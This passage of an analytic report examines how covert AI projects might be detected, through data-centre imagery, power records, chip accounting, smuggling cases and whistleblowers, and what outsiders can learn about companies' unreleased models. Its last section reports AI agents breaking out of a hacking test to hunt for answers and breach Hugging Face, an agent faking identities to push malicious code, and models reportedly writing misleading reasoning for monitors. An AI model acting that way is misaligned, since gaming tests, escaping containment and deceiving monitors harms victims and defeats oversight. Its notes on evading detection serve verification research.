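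The other half is not necessarily hidden, because the map mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, has less coverage outside the United States, and misses many sites below 100 megawatts. A data centre's absence from the map is therefore very weak evidence of concealment. Companies or newspapers had already mentioned most of the sites added when coverage tripled, so the increase doesn't mean that a covert site is now three times as likely to appear.

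### Why small sites disappear

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, examines how a data centre's appearance changes with its size. The paper assumes at first that nobody is trying to hide the data centre.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
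| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | Buildings with ordinary air conditioning |

The difference is mainly due to the economics of cooling. Large cooling-tower arrays make financial sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of cooling towers is unusual. The packaged air-conditioning units that would serve a site with 100 H100-equivalents look like those on 43 per cent of commercial buildings, so better cameras would not help much.

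Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if developers are actively hiding them, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a state would more probably hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building than on the seabed, where large training runs would be very hard to maintain.

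The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, which used an image classifier. The classifier correctly identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie well below 10 megawatts. The perfect score above 10 megawatts may also overstate the classifier's accuracy. If the sample had included 20 such sites, a classifier that misses 14 per cent of them would still have found all 20 about one time in twenty.

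*How to Catch a GPU* gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier, and the results of the earlier screening arithmetic depend heavily on that rate. The earlier estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts is probably too low, because it omits some company-owned and Chinese facilities. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres have a capacity above 0.1 megawatts. Searchers would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts, which is well within the range of a large AI site.

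Equating 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100-equivalents will also soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* reports that xAI's Atlanta site needs 17 megawatts for about 11,000 H100-equivalents, partly because some of its chips are older than the H100. Abilene gets about 1,240 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, and Google's planned fifth building in Omaha would get about 5,000. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold 50,000. What a satellite can detect depends on a site's cooling, so the detection limit makes more sense in megawatts. The amount of compute that fits below that limit will keep growing.

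Even a very large data centre can lack external cooling equipment, the best-known sign of such a site. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs Anthropic's models, is the largest on the map by IT power, at 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that the site cools its chips directly with air and has none of this equipment, so analysts follow its growth through finished roofs, backup generators and permits. Someone who looked only for cooling units could mistake it for a group of warehouses. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

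### What heat shows

Thermal images can show whether equipment that is visible in ordinary photographs is running. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although xAI had sought permits for only 15. Some people claimed that the company was just storing the others. Thermal images from the Southern Environmental Law Center then showed 33 of the 35 running, as HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution* reported.

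*Vulcan Weekly Research*, published by SynMax, a company that sells monitoring data, reports on drone flights over the first two buildings at Abilene. All the heat exchangers were warm, which SynMax called "definitive evidence of live AI workloads". But the heat proves only that something inside was using a lot of power. SynMax itself expects the next two buildings to give off some heat during testing, before they open.

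SynMax dates the opening of both buildings to 31 July 2025, based on an industry database, while Epoch AI dates Building 2 to late December. Some of the gap may come from different definitions, since a building can have its first computers running months before it is full. A building can also look cold in a thermal image because it is temporarily offline. In its first winter, Abilene went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

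Heat is a poor guide to what a data centre's computers are doing. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a satellite image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas, detailed enough to show heat from its cooling systems and substations. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* puts the site's power consumption at 700 megawatts, which is comparable to that of the largest AI data centres. An analyst with only the thermal image could easily have mistaken the mine for an AI site.

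Roofs also warm up in the sun. Masley, who criticised a study of land temperatures around data centres, argues that the sites look hot from space because they are buildings. A single image of a warm roof is therefore weak evidence of computing. Repeated images are better evidence because, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range day and night. Even then, the paper considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

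### What electricity records show

A data centre's electricity use is large and fairly steady, so utility records can reveal one in a building that looks ordinary from above. The records are also a better guide to how heavily the site is used than the capacity of its substation, because large AI data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI's estimate. But a foreign observer needs the utility's help to see the records, and smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily.

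Many developers now generate their own power. The companies building OpenAI's Stargate sites are adding 6.8 gigawatts of private generation, according to Cleanview. Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, gets power over separate lines from turbines on the grounds of a former power station across the state border in Mississippi. The developers may just want power sooner, but the grid operator's records then understate what a site uses. As private generation becomes normal, a large building with no matching utility account becomes less suspicious.

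National statistics are too coarse to reveal a single hidden site. China's data centres used 22.9 billion kilowatt-hours in the first quarter of 2026, an average of about 10.6 gigawatts and up 44 per cent in a year, according to industry figures in Blockport's *China maps 319,972 solar sites and 91,609 turbines with AI*. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would add about 130 megawatts, or 1.2 per cent, while ordinary growth added more than 3 gigawatts over the same year.

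Very frequent measurements of power use may reveal what the computers are doing. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a way to detect this pattern, using a model in which power use drops by about 30 per cent during each exchange. An inspector would need a meter that takes several readings a second, because a monthly electricity bill would not show the pattern.

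The test used synthetic data because real measurements from whole data centres are proprietary, so its accuracy at a working site is unknown. Batteries can also smooth out the rhythm. Operators may install them to protect the grid, so a smooth supply is not evidence of wrongdoing. A meter on the batteries would still pick up the rhythm, but the developer would have to let someone install it.

### Could Beijing Military City hide an AI project?

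In January 2025, the Financial Times reported, based on satellite images and accounts from American officials, that China was building a military complex south-west of Beijing. AsiaNews (2025) gives its area as at least 1,500 acres (600 hectares) and mentions a ban on drones and photographs. NDTV's *China Building Military Facility 10 Times Bigger Than Pentagon* adds that construction began in mid-2024 and that the images show deep holes. Many other outlets carried the story, but all were repeating the Financial Times.

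In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggested that the complex might also house a vast data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, but was giving a personal opinion. Webster argued that a military base would explain the secrecy, that the site has plenty of space, and that training works best on one large campus. Nearby Qinglong Lake could also cool the chips and partly mask their heat.

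Webster acknowledges that a preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that China would try to hide any that existed.

The main rival explanation is that the complex is a command centre, as American officials think. In press text reproduced in the online discussion *Beijing Military City*, a former senior US intelligence official expected it to replace the Cold War command centre in Beijing's Western Hills and protect leaders from bunker-busting bombs and nuclear weapons. Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, saw signs of several possible underground facilities linked by passageways, according to Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025). A command centre would probably also have servers for communications and military planning, so finding a data hall there would not prove that China was training frontier AI.

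The likelihood ratios below are rough judgements. They compare a complex that includes a large AI data centre with one that is only a command centre.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 acres of land | About 1 | A large headquarters could use the space too |
| Guards and a ban on photographs | About 1 | Normal at a secret military base |
| Deep holes and possible tunnels | About 1 | Expected for a nuclear bunker |
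| A lake nearby | About 1 | The lake is there whatever China builds |
| No reported sign of large-scale AI computing | Below 1 | A large AI site should have some chance of showing one |

If there is a 5 per cent chance that China has a covert AI project, and a one in five chance that such a project would be at this site, then the chance that the site hosts one is 1 per cent. If observers had a 30 per cent chance of noticing signs of a large AI site there by now, their failure to notice any lowers that estimate to 0.7 per cent. None of the published observations would raise it.

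Webster's point about the lake may even work against the theory, because a lake used for cooling could become another place to look for heat. Teague and colleagues estimate that 150 megawatts of heat, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment, would warm the surface of calm water by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer if the heat stayed near the top. They did not make this calculation for Qinglong Lake, and the result depends on the water's depth and movement.

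Evidence of an unusually large power supply would be far more informative. The full campus at Abilene needed a new one-gigawatt substation, and a project large enough for Webster's argument for a single huge campus to apply would probably need hundreds of megawatts, while a command bunker should need much less. If analysts found new power lines or generators able to supply hundreds of megawatts at Beijing Military City, along with unexplained warm water in the lake, they would have a serious reason to suspect a large data centre, though they would still have to find out what it was for.

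## Tracing chips, money and people

Satellites can show that a building uses a lot of power, but not which chips are inside. Investigators can also trace AI chips from the few factories that make them to their owners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying more on this method than on searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Payments, purchases and people also leave traces, but following people does more harm when the suspicion is wrong.

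### Why so few firms make AI chips

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips, and other firms manufacture nearly all of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung among the few companies that can make cutting-edge chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need. A new factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build.

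An underground group therefore has to buy, rent or steal its chips, though a large state may be able to make some. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally.

### Subtracting the known owners

If analysts know how many chips the industry has sold and who owns most of them, the remainder is the most that unknown owners could have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates sales from company revenue, chip prices and analysts' reports, then assigns the chips to buyers. For example, Nvidia says its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated each one's share.

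The table combines Epoch AI's ownership figures for the end of 2025 with the world total of 20.2 million mentioned earlier.

| | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (71%) | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| **Traced to these seven companies** | **15.7** |
| Bought legally or made in China | About 1.2 |
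| **Remainder** | **About 3.3** |

A remainder of 3.3 million H100-equivalents rules out a hidden project with 5 million, but not one with 100,000, which would be only 3 per cent of the remainder. Small errors in the world total change the remainder a lot. If the total were 5 per cent too high, the true remainder would be 2.3 million. The remainder also places no limit on a covert project that a named owner runs on its own chips.

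These figures are a year old, and the untraced remainder has probably grown. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's growth came mostly from customers outside the largest five, so the untraced share may be rising too.

### Why an untraced chip is not a hidden chip

Epoch AI lists a chip's owner as "other" when it cannot identify the owner from public information, and most such owners are not hiding anything. Many are neoclouds, the dozens of smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Projects backed by governments outside the United States provided about 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Research laboratories and ordinary companies own chips too, and Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Some chips are not yet running, because Epoch AI counts them when Nvidia delivers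 them, often to a server manufacturer, and installation can take months.

Part of the remainder may come from accounting errors. In April, Epoch AI (2026) discovered that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents. That is more than its central estimate of all the chips ever smuggled into China. An analyst who treated the remainder as a sign of secret projects would have mistaken this error for a very large one.

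Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, and Epoch AI does not track which country each chip is in. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that the two California buyers have Chinese owners. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Rented chips can stay abroad, on the books of a company that owns them legally, so a covert project that rented its compute would not appear in the remainder.

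### How many chips were smuggled into China?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first method starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the estimate to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that journalists and authorities have detected about a quarter of the total. This share is little more than a guess based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80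 per cent plausible. If 200,000 of the alleged chips reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at a rate of 10 per cent.

The second method multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers.

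The first method gives a central estimate of 530,000 and the second gives 700,000. Their agreement is weak evidence for either estimate, because the upper end of each range is about nine or ten times the lower end, and ranges that wide were very likely to overlap. The first method also depends on two cases, those of the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, for nearly 90 per cent of the alleged chips.

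Two other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its second method on the CNAS approach. Some of the underlying evidence is also weak. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and several sellers can advertise the same chips.

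Smuggling on this scale shows that a covert project in China could obtain advanced chips, but it is very weak evidence that one exists. Ordinary Chinese companies want the same chips, and selling them is legal inside China. One broker arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. The black market would probably be about the same size whether or not a covert project existed, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

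### What prosecutions and Jensen Huang's testimony added

Chip accounting can be applied to a single company, as in the case of Megaspeed. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have been in storage, in transit or in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had since imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

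In the other large case, prosecutors accuse several people of diverting up to $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers through a front company. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to Super Micro, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The guilty plea makes the largest case in Epoch AI's estimate more certain, but it does not show what share of all smuggling the authorities have detected.

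Further cases have followed. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers the arrest of a Californian company owner. At the prices in the Super Micro case, $300 million would buy about 17,000 H100-equivalents. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* reports that Gigabyte had sent the server to Malaysia. Gigabyte's shipping record was apparently accurate but covered only the first leg of the journey.

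On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. He said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. According to Huang, Nvidia later discovered that Megaspeed was unwilling to have some of its chips examined. He maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how chips move through the supply chain.

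Huang's admission is stronger evidence than his earlier denials because it was against his company's interest. Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny smuggling whether or not it was happening, so his denials were weak evidence that it wasn't. His testimony also shows that chip accounting is limited because even the manufacturer may not know where its chips go after the first sale. He said Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the press.

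### Money, purchases and careers

Investigators can use other records to decide which of the many untraced chips deserve attention. Suspicious patterns in each kind of record also have innocent explanations, and investigating them can harm people who have done nothing wrong.

| Evidence | Innocent explanation | Possible harm from a wrong suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Large payments through a new company | A data-centre deal that is still confidential | Banks freeze its accounts and lenders withdraw |
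| A buyer orders more servers than it can house | Its building is late, or it resells servers legally | Suppliers stop deliveries and the firm fails |
| A company quietly recruits training specialists | A start-up wants to surprise its competitors | Applicants lose visas or job offers |
| A researcher has no visible employer | Illness, family, or work at a private company | Police question friends and colleagues |
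| An insider reports a secret project | A mistake, a grudge or hope of a reward | Colleagues face searches and lose their jobs |

Tracing payments is most useful for detecting private groups. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) argues that authorities in a market economy can easily detect private purchases of AI hardware worth millions or billions of dollars. This looks optimistic given the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors allege that billions of dollars' worth of servers passed through one front company. A state can also hide the money in a military budget, where large secret payments are normal.

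A mismatch between a company's purchases and its facilities is much better evidence than a large purchase alone. According to the Super Micro indictment, the front company could not store or use the huge number of servers it was buying. Few honest businesses spend hundreds of millions of dollars on equipment they cannot install. But the mismatch is stronger evidence of smuggling than of a covert AI project, and investigators would still have to find the final user.

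Recruitment and careers are weaker evidence, because AI companies also hire secretly and many researchers publish nothing. But the number of people to watch is limited, since Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have skills relevant to frontier AI development. Scher suggests that intelligence services look for signs of hiring in financial records.

### The burden on people wrongly suspected

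Suppose an agency uses bank records and career gaps together to screen 20,000 researchers, 50 of whom work on a covert project. If the screen flags 60 per cent of those 50 and 3 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 30 people correctly and about 600 wrongly. Fewer than one flag in twenty will be correct, as with the buildings screened earlier.

Investigating people can harm the innocent more than photographing buildings by satellite does, because a researcher who wrongly comes under suspicion can lose a security clearance, a visa or a career. In January 2021 American agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, and accused him of hiding links with China in a grant application. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after learning that the rules had not required him to disclose those links. A search for covert AI projects could put similar pressure on researchers with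 foreign relatives or former colleagues abroad, whose ordinary contacts are more likely to look suspicious.

These harms make a false alarm worse, so an agency needs stronger evidence before it acts. It can reduce them by starting with records that affect nobody's reputation, such as aggregate chip sales, and by requiring several independent pieces of evidence before it questions anyone. It would also have to clear people explicitly and delete their files, because an unresolved suspicion can follow a researcher to the next job.

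### Eight ways to look for a covert project

Scher's paper catalogues 28 mechanisms that could help verify a ban on certain AI research. Twenty of them deal with declared organisations, declared chips or the spread of AI systems and methods, and only eight deal with covert projects. Scher ranks these eight in the following order, based on an informal assessment of costs and benefits:

1. whistleblowers
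2. intelligence gathering on known high-risk organisations and people
3. intelligence gathering to find unknown ones
4. interviews with researchers and officials
5. international search warrants and inspections
6. public orders from leaders to comply
7. polygraphs and other lie detection
8. sting operations

The sixth might encourage officials to report a secret project, but it can't detect one itself. Polygraphs are a poor choice for screening. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not established their reliability but argues that even weak signals could prompt further investigation. With 600 false flags already on the list, another unreliable test might spread more suspicion than it resolves. Sting operations have a related problem, because a researcher who answers a vague job offer may not know that the work is illegal.

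Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at a facility. To protect researchers from misconduct, Scher suggests their own government might oversee the interviews. In an authoritarian country, this oversight would discourage researchers from revealing anything their government wanted to hide.

### Would whistleblowers come forward?

Scher bases a proposed whistleblower programme on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. Company staff who report on a known employer have their own legal protections, but people inside a secret state project may need asylum, which Scher suggests extending to their families.

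Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not very effective against states, because a foreign programme often can't reach state employees. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The long silence around the Soviet biological weapons programme supports the lower rating for states.

Rewards for informants can help expose even a small group. If each of 20 members had a 0.1 per cent chance of talking in a given year, the group's chance of exposure would be about 2 per cent. If a reward raised each member's chance to 1 per cent, the group's would rise to about 18 per cent. But rewards also attract false reports, and acting on unchecked claims can do serious harm. The United States used false claims from an Iraqi informant known as Curveball to argue for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An agency would have to test reports against chip records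 or power data before acting on them.

### Underground groups

An underground group needs far fewer resources than a state to carry out some kinds of AI research. Scher cites a 2025 finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to come up with about half of the innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all computer clusters of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that tests its ideas properly will need more chips and be easier to notice.

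A group would pay 30 million dollars for 1,000 H100-equivalents at the earlier price of 30,000 dollars each, or perhaps twice as much on the black market. Those chips would make up only 0.03 per cent of the untraced remainder, and the building housing them could look like a supermarket from above, so chip accounting and satellites would almost certainly miss the group. Police would be more likely to find it through a dealer, a landlord, a bank or a disaffected member. They would also come across many similar but legal operations, such as small neoclouds, university laboratories and start-ups.

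A group's motive affects what evidence it leaves. People who think a ban on AI research is wrong might publish results or organise events, which would make them easier to find. A criminal gang would have no reason to do either. Scher expects academics and other researchers who defy a ban to make slow progress at best, unless they discover a new approach to AI. If so, most of the danger from underground groups would come from the few with substantial money or unusual ideas, so a search that treated every hobbyist as a threat would waste most of its effort.

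### Training spread over many small sites

Developers prefer to train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Newer methods reduce this exchange enough to train one model across distant sites over ordinary internet connections. Rahman ran simulations to test whether a developer could use these methods to evade limits on training while keeping every site too small to require registration.

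In the simulation, spreading training across sites made it more expensive but not impossible. For a mid-sized training run, the hardware costs about three times as much as it would at one site. The total cost ranges from a few million dollars for the strictest proposed limit to several billion for the highest limit now in law. An underground group might afford the lower end, but only a state or a very large company could afford the upper end.

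The results are least certain for the largest projects. The biggest published training run of this kind used roughly a hundredth of the compute that Rahman considers feasible, so the simulation extrapolates far beyond what anyone has demonstrated. It also assumes that the developer has enough good data and can keep the project going for up to two years.

Methods that look for heat and heavy power use would miss small sites, and Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would reveal them. But the project would need more chips, buildings and staff than a single data centre, and a larger workforce is more likely to leak. Finding one site could also lead inspectors to the others.

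Rahman therefore recommends combining whistleblower programmes with a chip registry, short-notice inspections and financial investigations. The registry would work best if chips could report their own location, but most existing chips cannot, and replacing them would take years. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty with the strictest limit, so the paper is partly a criticism of the institute's own proposal.

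### When less compute is enough

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Rahman uses an estimate that training efficiency has been tripling every year. If that continued, a system that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. At 30,000 dollars per chip, the chips' cost would fall from 300 million dollars to under 4 million over those four years, and cheaper chips would reduce it further.

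The search, which now has to cover a few dozen governments and large companies, would then include thousands of smaller firms, universities and private groups. False alarms would grow with the number of candidates, as they do for buildings. The share of candidates running covert projects would probably fall, because most of the newcomers would have no interest in building a dangerous system, but the number of covert projects could still rise.

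Restrictions on research could slow this process. Rahman assumes efficiency would improve by only 50 per cent a year under a strict treaty. At that rate, the same system would still need about 2,000 H100-equivalents after four years. Some of the most important improvements also work best at large scale, according to research Scher cites, so small groups may benefit less than average. A registry that starts while dangerous systems still need thousands of chips would therefore have some years to record who owns the chips, although those sold before it began would remain hard to trace.

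## What outsiders can learn about a company's unreleased AI

The largest AI developers are already known, though small ones may become harder to find as training gets cheaper. Public maps show the biggest data centres that OpenAI and Anthropic use, with estimates of their power and chips. But outsiders cannot see what work the chips are doing or how capable the resulting models are.

A leading AI company almost certainly has a stronger model than those it has released, because companies test each model for some time before they sell it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4 for the last five weeks of that period, but Microsoft confirmed this only on the day of the release. While the main question about a state is whether a covert project exists, the harder questions about a company are how far ahead its unreleased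 model is and what the company uses it for.

A company's silence reveals little about its unreleased AI, because companies keep quiet about ordinary trade secrets too. Silence can also hide weakness. According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, Meta delayed its next language model in 2026, and the model was reportedly worse than its rivals' current models and even than one Google had released the previous November. An observer who took the delay as a sign of a dangerous breakthrough would have been wrong.

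### From published recipes to closed models

AI research used to be more open. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its model GPT-2 but held back the largest version for nine months, citing the risk of misuse, and many researchers criticised the decision. A year later it still published full details of how it built GPT-3. That changed in 2023, when OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of its technical report, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered, since both led to the same omissions.

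Companies now usually publish test results and risk assessments with a new model, but little about how they made it. Noahpinion describes public disclosure as minimal for both closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. This makes Flyorov's method of looking for missing papers nearly useless against companies. A laboratory that stopped publishing its methods would have stood out in 2019, but now its competitors publish little about theirs either.

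Staff sometimes disclose information that a company's papers no longer contain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, as saying in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Such statements are useful, but they come from people with a product to sell.

Independent tests are a partial check. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's own measurements showed that its Mythos models started a faster trend in capability, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Anthropic and Epoch AI may have measured different things. But outside testers can only test models they can use, so a speed-up inside a company could take months to appear in their results.

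### How unreleased models became public in 2026

The public learned of several unreleased models in the second half of 2026, from companies, a victim, a government institute and anonymous employees.

| What became public | Who revealed it | When | What outsiders could have inferred earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased OpenAI model had helped hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | Hugging Face described the intruder, and OpenAI then identified it | 16 and 21 July | From 16 July, that somebody's AI agent was loose |
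| An Anthropic agent had tried to trick a real software developer during a test | The UK's AI Security Institute | 4 August | Very little |
| OpenAI's Astra had solved or advanced ten old problems in mathematics and computer science | OpenAI, which also briefed officials | By 6 August | That OpenAI was testing a successor to GPT-5.6 |
| A model stronger than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems | OpenAI | By 9 September | That work had continued after Astra |
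| A research version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis | An Anthropic mathematician | November | That Anthropic probably had a model comparable to OpenAI's |
| Some employees considered unreleased models too unsafe to release | More than two dozen anonymous sources | 24 November | That the models existed, but not what staff thought of them |

The Hugging Face case has the clearest timeline. The hack took place over the weekend of 11 July. Five days later, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent had carried out thousands of actions, and ten days after the hack, OpenAI said its models were responsible, as Tom's Hardware recounts. The agents had been taking a test of about 900 hacking problems, with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, and had broken out to look for the answers.

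According to Hugging Face's chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, the company's records showed that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored anything a human thief could sell. That behavior fits an AI agent trying to pass a hacking test much better than a criminal. It didn't show whose agent it was, so an observer who named a company on 16 July would have been guessing.

The first account was also incomplete. In late July, Fortune (2026) described the details as still emerging piecemeal. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that by the end of the month OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it had first reported. A technical report published on 26 August revealed that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, some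 of them weeks before the breach (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). OpenAI disbelieved or overlooked these signs even though it had the logs, which outsiders did not have.

As at Sverdlovsk, an accident exposed work that outsiders would otherwise have missed. But accidents are a poor way to count unreleased models, because a model that stays inside its test environment leaves nothing for a victim to find. No victim came forward in the British case either. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the agent created fake identities and tried to persuade a developer to approve malicious code, but caused no known harm. Without the institute's announcement, the developer might have seen only a few odd messages from strangers.

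Announced results are better evidence of capability. A correct proof of a famous conjecture is very hard to fake, so it shows that the company's best model can do at least that much. The model may be more capable, though, and the proof is little evidence of its skill at hacking or deception. Companies also choose what to announce. OpenAI had an obvious reason to publicise the Millennium Prize proof, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) called a historic breakthrough, but no comparable reason to publicise a model unusually good at evading its monitors.

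Competition sometimes makes companies announce models early. In October, Google presented Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after its predecessor and before the public could use it, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI #192*. In the spring, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview while restricting it to about forty organisations, although no regulator required it to do either. If a company would gain customers by announcing a capability but says nothing for months, it is therefore slightly less likely to have that capability. This reasoning fails for capabilities that would alarm customers or regulators, which matter most here.

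### What two dozen anonymous sources add

The November leak came from people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

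The leak's sources are not independent, because employees of one company read the same internal test results and argue in the same meetings. Alarmed employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so the leak is good evidence that some employees are seriously worried, but weaker evidence of how many are.

The claim that stronger unreleased models existed adds little, because anyone who had followed the summer's announcements already knew it. Mills lists the mathematical proofs and the Hugging Face hack as public signs of their power. The new and more worrying claim is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. An outsider could not have inferred this from data-centre images, chip sales or a proof.

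In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson mentioned delays to the early training of a recent model to allow for more security, and OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases. Neither is quoted disputing that the unreleased models are much stronger. This mildly supports the story, since a company would probably correct a harmful claim that was plainly false, though it might also refuse to discuss unreleased products at all.

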